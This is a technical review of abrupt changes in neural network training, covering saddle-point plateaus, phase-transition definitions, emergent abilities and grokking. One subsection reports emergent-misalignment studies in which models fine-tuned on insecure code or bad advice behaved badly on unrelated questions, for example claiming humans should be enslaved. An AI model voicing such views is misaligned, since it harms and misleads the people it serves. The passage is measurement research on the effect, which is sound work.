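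Some networks leave the route early. The tanh function, an older alternative to ReLU, is nearly linear close to zero, so a two-layer tanh network develops low-rank weights just as a linear network does. But tanh flattens out for larger inputs, and neurons with proportional weights then stop being proportional. After that, nothing guides the network to the next saddle, and the theory cannot predict what happens after the first drop.

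In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied how deep ReLU networks leave the saddle at zero. They proved that, in the direction in which the weights can grow fastest, the later layers are close to rank one. The guaranteed gap between a layer's largest singular value and its others grows with the fourth root of the layer's position, so it only doubles between layers 1 and 16.

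The first layers can have higher rank. In one example, a three-layer network has to fit eight points on a circle with alternating targets. The fastest escape with rank-one weights in every layer has a speed of 0.414, but a rank-two first layer allows 0.5. Wider networks were more likely to find the faster escape. Bantzis and colleagues also trained a six-layer network on MNIST and saw two plateaus. After the first escape, one singular value dominated each layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and another became prominent towards the end of training. This fits a series of saddles of increasing rank, but their proof covers only the first escape, and the rest is a conjecture.

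The length of the first plateau is better understood. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) analysed deep networks that have smooth activation functions and whose first r layers start with small weights of scale ε. In a simplified chain of r small weights, each weight grows in proportion to the product of the others, which gives an equation of the form dw/dt = w^(r − 1). With one small layer, the length of the plateau does not depend on ε. With two, it grows as log(1/ε), and with three or more, it grows as 1/ε^(r − 2). Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore makes the plateau about 1.5 times as long for two small layers, 10 times for three and 100 times for four. The total number of layers changes this length only by a constant factor.

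Rawal and DeWeese also found a limit to learning in stages. If the network outputs a single number, all the features it can detect near the saddle begin to grow together, in proportions fixed by the data and the target, so the first drop in the loss can reflect several features.

### Beyond small initial weights

All these results depend on the initial weights. As the scale of the random initial weights increases, plateaus become shorter and less distinct. With large weights they generally disappear, because the network starts too far from the regions where it would behave like a narrower one. At intermediate scales, Zhang, Saxe and Latham found that networks still learned roughly from simple to complex, even when the loss curve had no obvious steps.

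The loss curve depends on the structure of the initial weights as well as their size. If a linear network starts with large, low-rank weights, its loss first drops quickly and then reaches plateaus. If the initial rank is exactly what the task requires, the loss falls quickly with no plateau. The network still learns features in this case, so a smooth loss curve does not prove that training was lazy.

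Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, link saddle points to sudden changes in a more conventional digit classifier. These changes appear as a penalty on large weights increases, not over the course of training. The researchers added the penalty to the loss of a network with two hidden layers, increased it in small steps, and trained the network until it settled at each one. The error rose smoothly for a while and then jumped, with five main jumps in all. At each jump the network lost its ability to recognise particular digits.

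A jump occurs when a solution with smaller weights and a larger error becomes the better compromise. The error curves downwards along a stretch between the old and new solutions, and the penalty turns this into a saddle. Ersoy and colleagues measured the Hessian close to one of the jumps and found the negative curvature they expected. Three networks trained from different starting points also jumped at the same distances from zero. The experiment is good evidence that saddles separate solutions that recognise different sets of digits. It doesn't show that a network trained in the usual way passes those saddles one by one, because the researchers let training finish at each value of the penalty.

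Most of the theory also describes gradient flow, whereas language models train with finite steps on random batches. Random noise can push a network away from a saddle sooner than gradient flow would. Transformers also have many layers of different kinds, and skip connections that let information bypass layers. Zhang, Saxe and Latham found that small networks with skip connections still had plateaus, but shorter ones, because the skipped layers could stay near zero while the others learned. They also saw a similar sudden drop in loss with a single layer of softmax attention. They leave open which layers of a full transformer would take on new units at each stage. Barez and colleagues suggest that attention heads may specialise as small initial differences between them grow, but they say the connection with saddle-to-saddle dynamics is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

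## What counts as a phase transition in training

Researchers often call sudden changes, like the drops in the previous section, phase transitions. The term has a precise meaning in physics, but in work on neural networks it covers several things, which differ in what the researcher varies.

| Use of the term | What varies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | An external condition, such as temperature | A property of the whole system, such as density |
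| Learnability | The amount of training data relative to the size of the inputs or the network | Whether training can find a certain solution |
| Training time | The number of steps | The loss, behaviour or internals of one network |
| Emergent abilities | The scale of the model | The behaviour of finished models |

### The meaning in physics

When water boils at normal pressure, its density falls by a factor of about 1,600. Temperature is the control parameter, the condition an experimenter varies. Density is an order parameter, a number that measures which phase a system is in. At a phase transition, the order parameter changes in a singular way as the control parameter passes a critical value, meaning that its graph has a jump or a kink that stays sharp at any magnification.

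*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes the standard distinction between first-order and continuous phase transitions. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the order parameter jumps, and both phases can coexist. First-order transitions often show hysteresis, meaning that the system's state depends on its history. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid well below 0 °C. In a continuous transition, the order parameter starts to grow from zero at a definite point, without a jump, as the magnetisation of iron does when the metal cools below 770 °C.

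A transition is strictly singular only in an infinitely large system. Suppose, for example, that each voter independently votes yes with the same probability. With 101 voters, raising this probability from 45% to 55% raises the chance of a yes majority from about 16% to 84%. With 10,001 voters, the same change raises it from practically 0% to 100%. The chance of a yes majority rises more steeply as the number of voters grows, but it has a true jump only with infinitely many voters.

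A piece of iron contains so many atoms that the difference between it and an infinite system doesn't matter. A neural network is far smaller. Under gradient flow, a finite network with smooth activation functions changes smoothly, so its loss can drop steeply but never has a true singularity. The drops near saddle points do approach a singularity in a different limit, where the initial weights shrink toward zero and each drop takes up an ever smaller share of training.

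### Two transitions that theorists can calculate

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study a threshold in the amount of data. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the target depends on only a few weighted sums of them. In one example, the target is the square of a single weighted sum, and a network with one neuron has to find the weights. This is difficult because sums of 2 and −2 give the same target, so correlations between inputs and targets contain no information about the weights.

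Montanari and Wang proved that, when d is very large, gradient descent makes no progress on such a hidden direction in any fixed number of steps. It fits what it can, and the gradient becomes small. If there are enough examples per input dimension, the Hessian then has a negative eigenvalue, separate from the rest, whose eigenvector partly aligns with the hidden direction. Training can escape along this eigenvector, as it does from a saddle point. With fewer examples, no eigenvector of the Hessian contains information about the hidden direction.

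For the single neuron, the predicted threshold is about 6 examples per input dimension, or 6,000 examples when the dimension d is 1,000, while a specially designed algorithm needs only about 500. The threshold therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the task. Starting from a well-chosen guess instead of random weights lowered it about fivefold. Montanari and Wang ran 60 trials per setting, with d between 1,000 and 4,000, and the success rates matched the prediction. They proved the change in the Hessian, but they rely on a heuristic argument and the simulations to connect that change to the outcome of long training.

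With 17.5 examples per input number, the neuron first overfitted its training data and then improved abruptly on new examples, which is an instance of grokking. Closer to the threshold, this improvement comes later. The control parameter in this theory is the amount of data, and the sudden improvement during training occurs because that amount is above the threshold.

In Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, the transition happens as training proceeds. A linear network with random initial weights learns to imitate a "teacher" whose weight matrix contains a single pattern. Multiplying the network's weight matrix by its own transpose gives a table whose eigenvalues initially fill a continuous band, called the bulk. Each training step shrinks the random part and adds some of the teacher's pattern. Eventually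 one eigenvalue detaches from the bulk, which mathematicians call a Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. For a learning rate η below 1, this happens at step

$$t_c = -\frac{\ln\left(1 + r^{1/4}\sigma\right)}{\ln(1-\eta)}$$

where r is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, and σ sets the scale of the initial weights. The order parameter is the squared overlap between the teacher's pattern and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. With r = 0.5, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the transition comes after 5.8 steps, and the formulas of Park and colleagues give the following values for very large networks.

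| Step | Squared overlap | Loss compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 0 | 43% |
| 6 | 0.11 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.65 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.5% |

The overlap starts growing from zero at a definite moment, so the transition is continuous. The loss falls by 19% at every step, both before and after the transition. A transition can therefore meet a strict definition even if learning doesn't speed up.

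Real networks have no known teacher to compare with, so Park and colleagues compare the leading eigenvectors of networks that started from different random weights. These eigenvectors become similar if training has found the same structure in each network. Their simulations showed a comparable transition in nonlinear networks and on real datasets, but the formula for its timing is exact only in the linear case.

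### A test with networks of different sizes

Physicists can look for a transition in finite systems by measuring the same quantity at several sizes, a technique called finite-size scaling. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, applied it to small networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, that learn XOR. This function takes two binary inputs and is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

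Wang fed the gradients from training into a procedure borrowed from earthquake models. Parameters with large gradients pass part of them on to their neighbours in an artificial network of connections, which can set off an avalanche. The size of the largest avalanche grew as N^D, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent D was about 0.9 before the networks learned the task and 1.2 afterwards, while random gradients gave about 1. From the smallest network to the largest, an exponent of 0.9 makes the largest avalanche about 18 times as large, and 1.2 makes it about 47 times as large. Wang interprets the crossing of D = 1 as a phase transition.

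The result suggests that gradients become more strongly coordinated as the network learns, but it doesn't meet the physical definition of a phase transition. D changes gradually during training and has no singularity at 1. Wang varies network size to measure how avalanches grow, but doesn't test whether the jump in accuracy becomes steeper in larger networks, as the vote does with more voters. A 25-fold range of sizes is also narrow for estimating exponents. XOR has only four possible inputs and the networks train on all of them, so the experiment can't show generalisation to new examples. However, Wang refers to a companion study that found the same pattern in a transformer with separate test data.

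Others use the term more loosely. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) studies the effect of varying β in DPO, the setting that controls how closely a model stays to its starting point. It applies the term to changes that happen over a narrow range, depend on the order of training and differ between random seeds, and explicitly makes no claim about critical exponents or mechanisms. Mistral 7B's results on logic tests changed abruptly, while two other models of similar size showed no such pattern under the same procedure. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and saw several word statistics shift together as its output changed from fragments to words. This is evidence of a rapid change in training, but with only one model they couldn't test how the change depends on size.

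### Jumps that come from the metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most reported jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

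Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Each token correct | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 85% | 1.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
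| 98% | 0.2 | 82% |

As accuracy per token rises smoothly from 80% to 98%, exact matches rise from 11% to 82%. At 50% per token, a model will probably get none of 100 test questions right and will seem to lack the ability entirely. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, but they found that treating them as independent reproduces the reported curves reasonably well.

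"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using four GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers appeared to jump with model size. When the researchers instead counted the digits that needed changing in each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the right option is the most probable. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a suitable metric.

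This is strong evidence against treating a jump in a score as a jump inside the model. The scores still matter, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the notion of emergence.

In one reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 tasks. Performance improved from the start on eight tasks. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths problems in English and Chinese, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

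Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous measures for the two sets of exam questions. The probability of the correct option also started to rise at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved somewhat even before that point, though the researchers note that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better answers. The choice of metric alone therefore doesn't explain the threshold. But performance rises gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends instead of jumping. Models of all three sizes follow roughly the same curve, with no sign that the bend gets sharper in larger models.

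### Sudden changes within a smooth loss

Averaging can smooth out sudden changes. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn many separate skills, or quanta, each of which is either present or absent, and that they learn the most frequently used skills first.

Suppose the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k², and a missing skill adds to the loss each time it is needed. After the network has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/n. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the remaining loss by only about 1%, so the loss curve looks smooth even though the network learns each skill abruptly. If the network needs a fixed number of relevant examples for each skill, learning the k-th takes time proportional to k², and the loss falls as one over the square root of training time. This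 is a power law, and researchers observe similar curves when they train larger models or use more data.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets. In language models, they grouped tokens by their gradients and tentatively found that the frequencies of the resulting skills follow a power law with about the right exponent. This supports the assumed frequencies more than sudden learning, because many gradual improvements could also add up to a power law. The predicted speed also depends on other assumptions. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the model with one in which networks learn skills one after another at a steady rate. In the example above, the second model's loss would fall in inverse proportion to training time. According to the paper, neither model fully describes how real networks scale.

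Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes without deciding in advance which skills to test. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss by example and by direction of movement in parameter space. For each example x, it approximates the change in loss between two checkpoints as

$$\ell(\theta_{t+1},x)-\ell(\theta_t,x)\approx\sum_b \big(b\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_t,x)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)+\text{curvature terms}$$

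where each b is a direction. If the gradient for an example is −3 along one direction and 1 along another, and training moves the parameters by 0.1 and 0.2 along them, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2. The example's own loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.1. The researchers choose directions in which the loss curves most strongly, add up the changes over training, and group examples whose curves have similar shapes.

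In a test of POLCA, a transformer with 9 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers. When the output digits were grouped by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the positions of the digits, but carries made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, one group was 97% carries. About 35% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after the overall loss had flattened, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

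In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions the researchers kept had at least one group of examples with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The groups show which examples improved together, but not which training data caused the improvement.

POLCA provides better evidence that models learn separate skills than that they learn them suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, which even a gentle curve has. They also discard directions and examples for which the loss rises overall. Many of the plotted curves drop steeply, but the count of breakthroughs doesn't measure steepness. The method also requires closely spaced checkpoints and compute-intensive calculations with the Hessian, and so far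 the researchers have applied it only to small models.

A network can master a task abruptly after gradually learning the internal features for it. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports this in networks that saw each training example only once.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the difference between a sudden change in a model and a sudden jump in its score matters for safety. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was fine-tuned to write insecure code and began to behave badly on unrelated questions, claiming, for example, that humans should be enslaved. Later experiments produced similar effects by fine-tuning models on bad medical or financial advice. Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the shift coincided with an abrupt change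 in the direction of the weights added by fine-tuning.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model became misaligned, and the direction of training changed suddenly around step 200 of the first stage. But this change did not coincide with the misbehaviour or recur when training returned to risky advice.

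The model also seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice and then to resist further risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. The experiment covers one model and mainly one dataset, so it doesn't rule out an internal transition elsewhere, but it shows that a sudden recovery can come from an irrelevant property of the data.

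The usual score can also make a steady change look like an accelerating one. Rao and colleagues, following earlier work, had another model rate each answer from 0 to 100 and counted the answer as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 and the average falls steadily from 60 to 45 to 30, the share below 30 rises from 2% to 16% to 50%.

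Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used average ratings from 0 to 10 instead. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a control copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure examples from that of fine-tuning in general. Only two models, each with over 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their two runs. In one run of the larger, DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference from the control stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew quickly. By then the model had learned 93% of the coding task.

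A graded score also shows a late and fairly rapid change in this run. Across the seven affected runs, models had learned between 75% and 100% of the task at the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. But significance is another threshold, and even a slowly growing difference will cross it at some step. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Arnold and Lörch, who found that alignment made up only about 3% of the overall change in behaviour and declined after style and persona had changed. A measure of overall behaviour could therefore jump at a different time from a measure of alignment.

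If aligned and misaligned models were separate phases, different training schedules might reach either one while learning the narrow task equally well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. But Schreiber and Goldstein removed about three quarters of the misalignment in GPT-4o by using a much lower learning rate, and kept 98% of its task performance. The two findings are compatible because a model can perform a task almost as well at a somewhat higher loss.

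The evidence so far supports a late and sometimes rapid change in behaviour, but not a reproducible transition inside the model. The choice of behaviour to measure also matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single safety score mixes faults the model already had, faults close to the training task and new ones. It measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, before and after fine-tuning.

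### Tests for a claimed transition

A researcher who claims a transition should name the order parameter and the control parameter in advance, because among hundreds of possible measures some will change abruptly by chance. The researcher should then score the same outputs on a continuous scale, with enough test questions to detect low success rates, and attribute the jump to the metric if it disappears.

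Researchers should save several checkpoints during the change. They should also repeat the run with different random seeds and plot each run separately, because if ten networks jump at different times, their average rises gradually. A control run with matched data and the same learning rates can show whether the change depends on the content of the data or would have happened anyway.

A good fit to an S-shaped curve is weak evidence of a phase transition. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* treats emergent abilities as phase transitions and reports that such a curve fits in 47 of 48 comparisons. But two-layer linear networks also produce S-shaped curves, and those curves are smooth everywhere.

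A change is a phase transition in the physical sense only if it becomes steeper as the system grows. In the vote, 100 times as many voters make the uncertain range ten times narrower, and an experimenter can look for a similar trend in networks of increasing width. To show that the transition is first-order, the experimenter also has to test for hysteresis by raising the control parameter past the critical value and then lowering it again. The network has to settle at each value, as it did in the weight-penalty experiment by Ersoy and colleagues. Otherwise it will lag behind the control parameter in both directions, and the lag will look like hysteresis.

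## Grokking: generalising long after the training data have been fitted

A network that groks fits its training data early, stays near chance on new examples for a long time, and then learns to get them right. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the setting in which researchers have most completely shown a mechanism forming before behaviour changes. The networks involved are small enough for researchers to examine their internal workings in detail.

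### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on arithmetic modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, like hours on a clock, so 90 + 10 is 3. An operation such as addition therefore has a finite table of answers. The network trained on part of the table and had to fill in the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

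In the best-known run, the operation was division and the training data were half the table. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly moved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues tested this on another task, combining permutations of five objects, by varying the share of the table used for training. When the share was around 25% to 30%, removing one percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%, so reducing the share from 30% to 25% would make that time five to eight times as long. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose more closely together.

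Weight decay more than halved the data the networks needed, compared with most other changes to training. But the best-known run didn't use weight decay, which is a problem for several explanations of grokking.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles by rotation.

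The method is easier to follow modulo 7. The numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Adding the angles gives 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°. That is the position of 2, which equals 5 + 4 modulo 7.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which gives (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. Its attention and perceptron layers combine them using two identities from trigonometry:

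$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The result is (−0.22, 0.97), the point for 2. The output layer then gives each candidate answer a logit proportional to the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and this one. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and smaller for all others.

On a single circle, the right answer barely wins if there are many numbers. Modulo 113, its two neighbours have a cosine of 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles on which the numbers come in different orders. At frequency 2, for example, each number is twice as far round the circle as at frequency 1. Here are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7:

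| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The margin over the closest alternative grows from 0.38 to 1.60. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. Deleting any of them from its logits raised the loss significantly, and keeping only these five lowered the loss by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network adds in this way.

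### Growth during the plateau

A progress measure is a number computed from a network's internals that tracks a mechanism as it forms, before the network's behaviour changes. Nanda and colleagues defined two, based on the five frequencies in the finished network. They computed the restricted loss by keeping only those frequencies in the logits of an earlier checkpoint, so it is low if the checkpoint can already add by rotation. They computed the excluded loss by removing the five frequencies and measuring the loss on the training pairs, so it is low if the checkpoint can answer those pairs from memory.

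| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, training and test loss are both flat, so the network's behaviour shows no progress. But the excluded loss rises, which means the network relies less and less on memorised answers, even for the pairs it trained on.

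The growing circuit doesn't help with new pairs at first because the memorising components still affect the logits. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a logit of 4 and the memorising components give a wrong answer a logit of 6, so the network gets the sum wrong. If the two logits gradually change to 6 and 4, the network's answer switches from wrong to right when they cross.

As with the drops near saddle points, the timing of this drop doesn't show which data produced the ability, since every epoch used the same pairs. The timing is also hard to know in advance, because researchers can compute these measures only after finding the key frequencies in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the drop would come.

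### Three explanations for the delay

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that grokking occurs when two circuits can fit the same training data and the one that generalises is more efficient but takes longer to learn. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Weight decay gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit at the expense of the other.

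A memorising circuit has to store every training example, whereas the rotation circuit is the same however many there are. If, for example, memorising takes one unit of squared norm per example and rotation takes 1,000 units in total, memorising is more efficient below 1,000 examples and rotation is more efficient above. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size.

This led them to predict ungrokking: a network that has generalised should lose the ability if it continues training on a small enough part of its data. They confirmed this on modular addition and several other tasks. Test accuracy fell sharply below a certain dataset size, which did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Removing data was enough to cause this loss, since the networks received no new or misleading examples.

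Close to the critical size, training might also end with a mixture of the two circuits, and test accuracy would then rise late but only partway. At least 6 of 200 runs showed this "semi-grokking", and one example ended at 83% test accuracy. This outcome is consistent with the theory but doesn't necessarily follow from it, so ungrokking is the stronger test.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, place the cause at the start of training, in initial weights that are too large. They found that a network can fit its training data at any sufficiently large norm but generalises best near an intermediate one. A network that starts above this level fits the data quickly, and weight decay then has to shrink its weights. If weight decay removes a fraction γ of each weight per step, this takes about

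$$t = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$$

steps, where w₀ is the initial norm and w_c the norm at which the network generalises. Starting at twice the right norm gives a delay of about 690 steps if γ is 0.001, and ten times as long if γ is 0.0001.

If Liu and colleagues are right, large initial weights should cause grokking on ordinary data too. They produced grokking with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, although they also had to use small training sets, such as 1,000 digits instead of 60,000. With initial weights six times their usual size, a network overfitted 1,000 film reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000 steps. The change was less sharp than in arithmetic. Holding the weight norm at a low value almost eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task.

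In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue that large initial weights matter because they make training lazy, so the network first fits the data using its random initial features. If these don't suit the task, the network generalises badly until it learns better features.

According to this account, grokking needs an intermediate amount of data. If the target is the square of a weighted sum of 100 inputs, then, ignoring constant factors, lazy training needs about 100² = 10,000 examples to generalise, while feature learning needs about 100. With a dataset between these sizes, a network that starts lazily can fit its data early and generalise later.

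The account also predicts that the delay will shrink if training becomes less lazy, even with the same initial weights. Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A small enough constant removed grokking from the digit classifier of Liu and colleagues and from the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. In another experiment, a two-layer network grokked modular addition without weight decay, while its parameter norm increased. The other two explanations can't cover that case as they stand.

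### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, extend the idea that weights have to shrink. Their law gives the number of steps between 99% training accuracy (T_mem) and 99% test accuracy (T_grok):

$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}\right)$$

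The fraction compares the squared parameter norm when the network has just fitted the data with its value after generalisation. γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks, and Θ means the two sides agree up to a constant factor.

In the main experiments, weight decay removes 0.1% of each weight per step, which shrinks the squared norm by about 0.2%. The table uses γ = 0.002, a constant factor of 1, and the average norms that Truong and colleagues report.

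| Task | Squared norm after fitting | Squared norm at the end | Predicted delay | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,700 | 2,086 |
| Addition modulo 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,300 | 950 |
| Addition modulo 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,000 | 585 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 9,622 | 394 | 1,600 | 3,320 |
| Sparse parity, 20 bits | 141 | 231 | None | 0 |

The formula gets the order of the delays right for addition. Across 49 runs with seven primes, predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. But the formula underestimates how much the delays differ. From modulo 53 to modulo 127, the predicted delay falls by 40% and the measured one by 72%. Multiplication modulo 97 took 3.5 times as long as addition, but the norms explain an increase of only about 20%. The rate that Truong and colleagues fitted to the actual decline of the squared norm was also lower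 than the formula assumes, at about 0.0014, which would make all the predicted delays about 40% longer.

The predicted effect of the learning rate is similarly rough. If the norms stay the same, a learning rate 20 times lower should make the delay 20 times longer, but the networks took about 120 times as long to generalise.

In sparse parity, the network receives a string of bits and must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd. In all 15 runs, the squared norm was larger at the end of training than when the network first fitted the data. The law predicts no delay here, and there was none. This supports the law, though researchers know the final norm only after training. In 60 runs of modular addition, Truong and colleagues instead estimated the final norm from the first 100 steps after fitting. The predicted delay was off by 35% on average and nearly always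 too long.

The law assumes weight decay, so it doesn't cover the best-known run of Power and colleagues or the networks that Kumar and colleagues trained without weight decay.

### Networks that skip the delay

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed a transformer before training to give it fewer ways to memorise. One version repeatedly rescales the representation at each position to length 1, so only its direction can carry information, and limits the size of the logits. These changes cut the average time to generalise on addition modulo 113 from about 54,000 epochs to 2,400, and training and test accuracy rose together.

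Another version gives every token the same attention weight. With this change alone, all ten runs generalised without the usual delay. Addition doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, so the network loses nothing the task requires.

Yildirim suggests that limiting the representations prevents high-norm solutions that memorise the training data. If so, the law would explain why there was no delay. But the limit applies to the network's activity, not directly to its weights. The modified network also generalised just as quickly without weight decay, where the law doesn't apply.

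The same limit was harmful when the task was to combine permutations, where order matters. All 20 modified networks fitted the training data, but none generalised within 100,000 epochs, whereas 16 of 20 standard networks did. Removing the delay this way therefore requires knowing something about the solution beforehand.

### Which frequencies win

Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies to do addition, but other frequencies would also have worked. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the selection as a kind of lottery, in which frequencies compete within each neuron and the random initial weights favour one of them.

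*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains why frequencies matter. Adding a fixed number moves every number the same distance around the circle. A wave keeps its shape under such a shift, so in a two-layer network with small weights, waves of different frequencies grow almost independently.

For each frequency, a neuron has three amplitudes, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. Each grows in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks it. If all three have the same size x and their phases match, the equation is

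$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Cx^2 - \lambda x$$

where λ is the strength of weight decay and C is a positive constant. With C = 1 and λ = 0.01, an amplitude of 0.012 grows and one of 0.008 shrinks towards zero. Weight decay thus sets a threshold for survival. Above it, the largest amplitude pulls further ahead, as in the simplified attention heads that Zhang, Saxe and Latham studied.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on data in which a tenth of the answers were random. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything and got none of the test pairs right. With moderate weight decay, it generalised and no longer reproduced the random answers. They then calculated how much the correct and random examples each contributed to the growth of neurons, and found that neurons dominated by a single frequency grew mainly because of the correct examples. Studies of grokking rarely link part of a mechanism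 to part of the training data in this way. However, the theory describes the early growth of small weights and doesn't predict how long the delay before generalisation lasts.

### Different causes under different conditions

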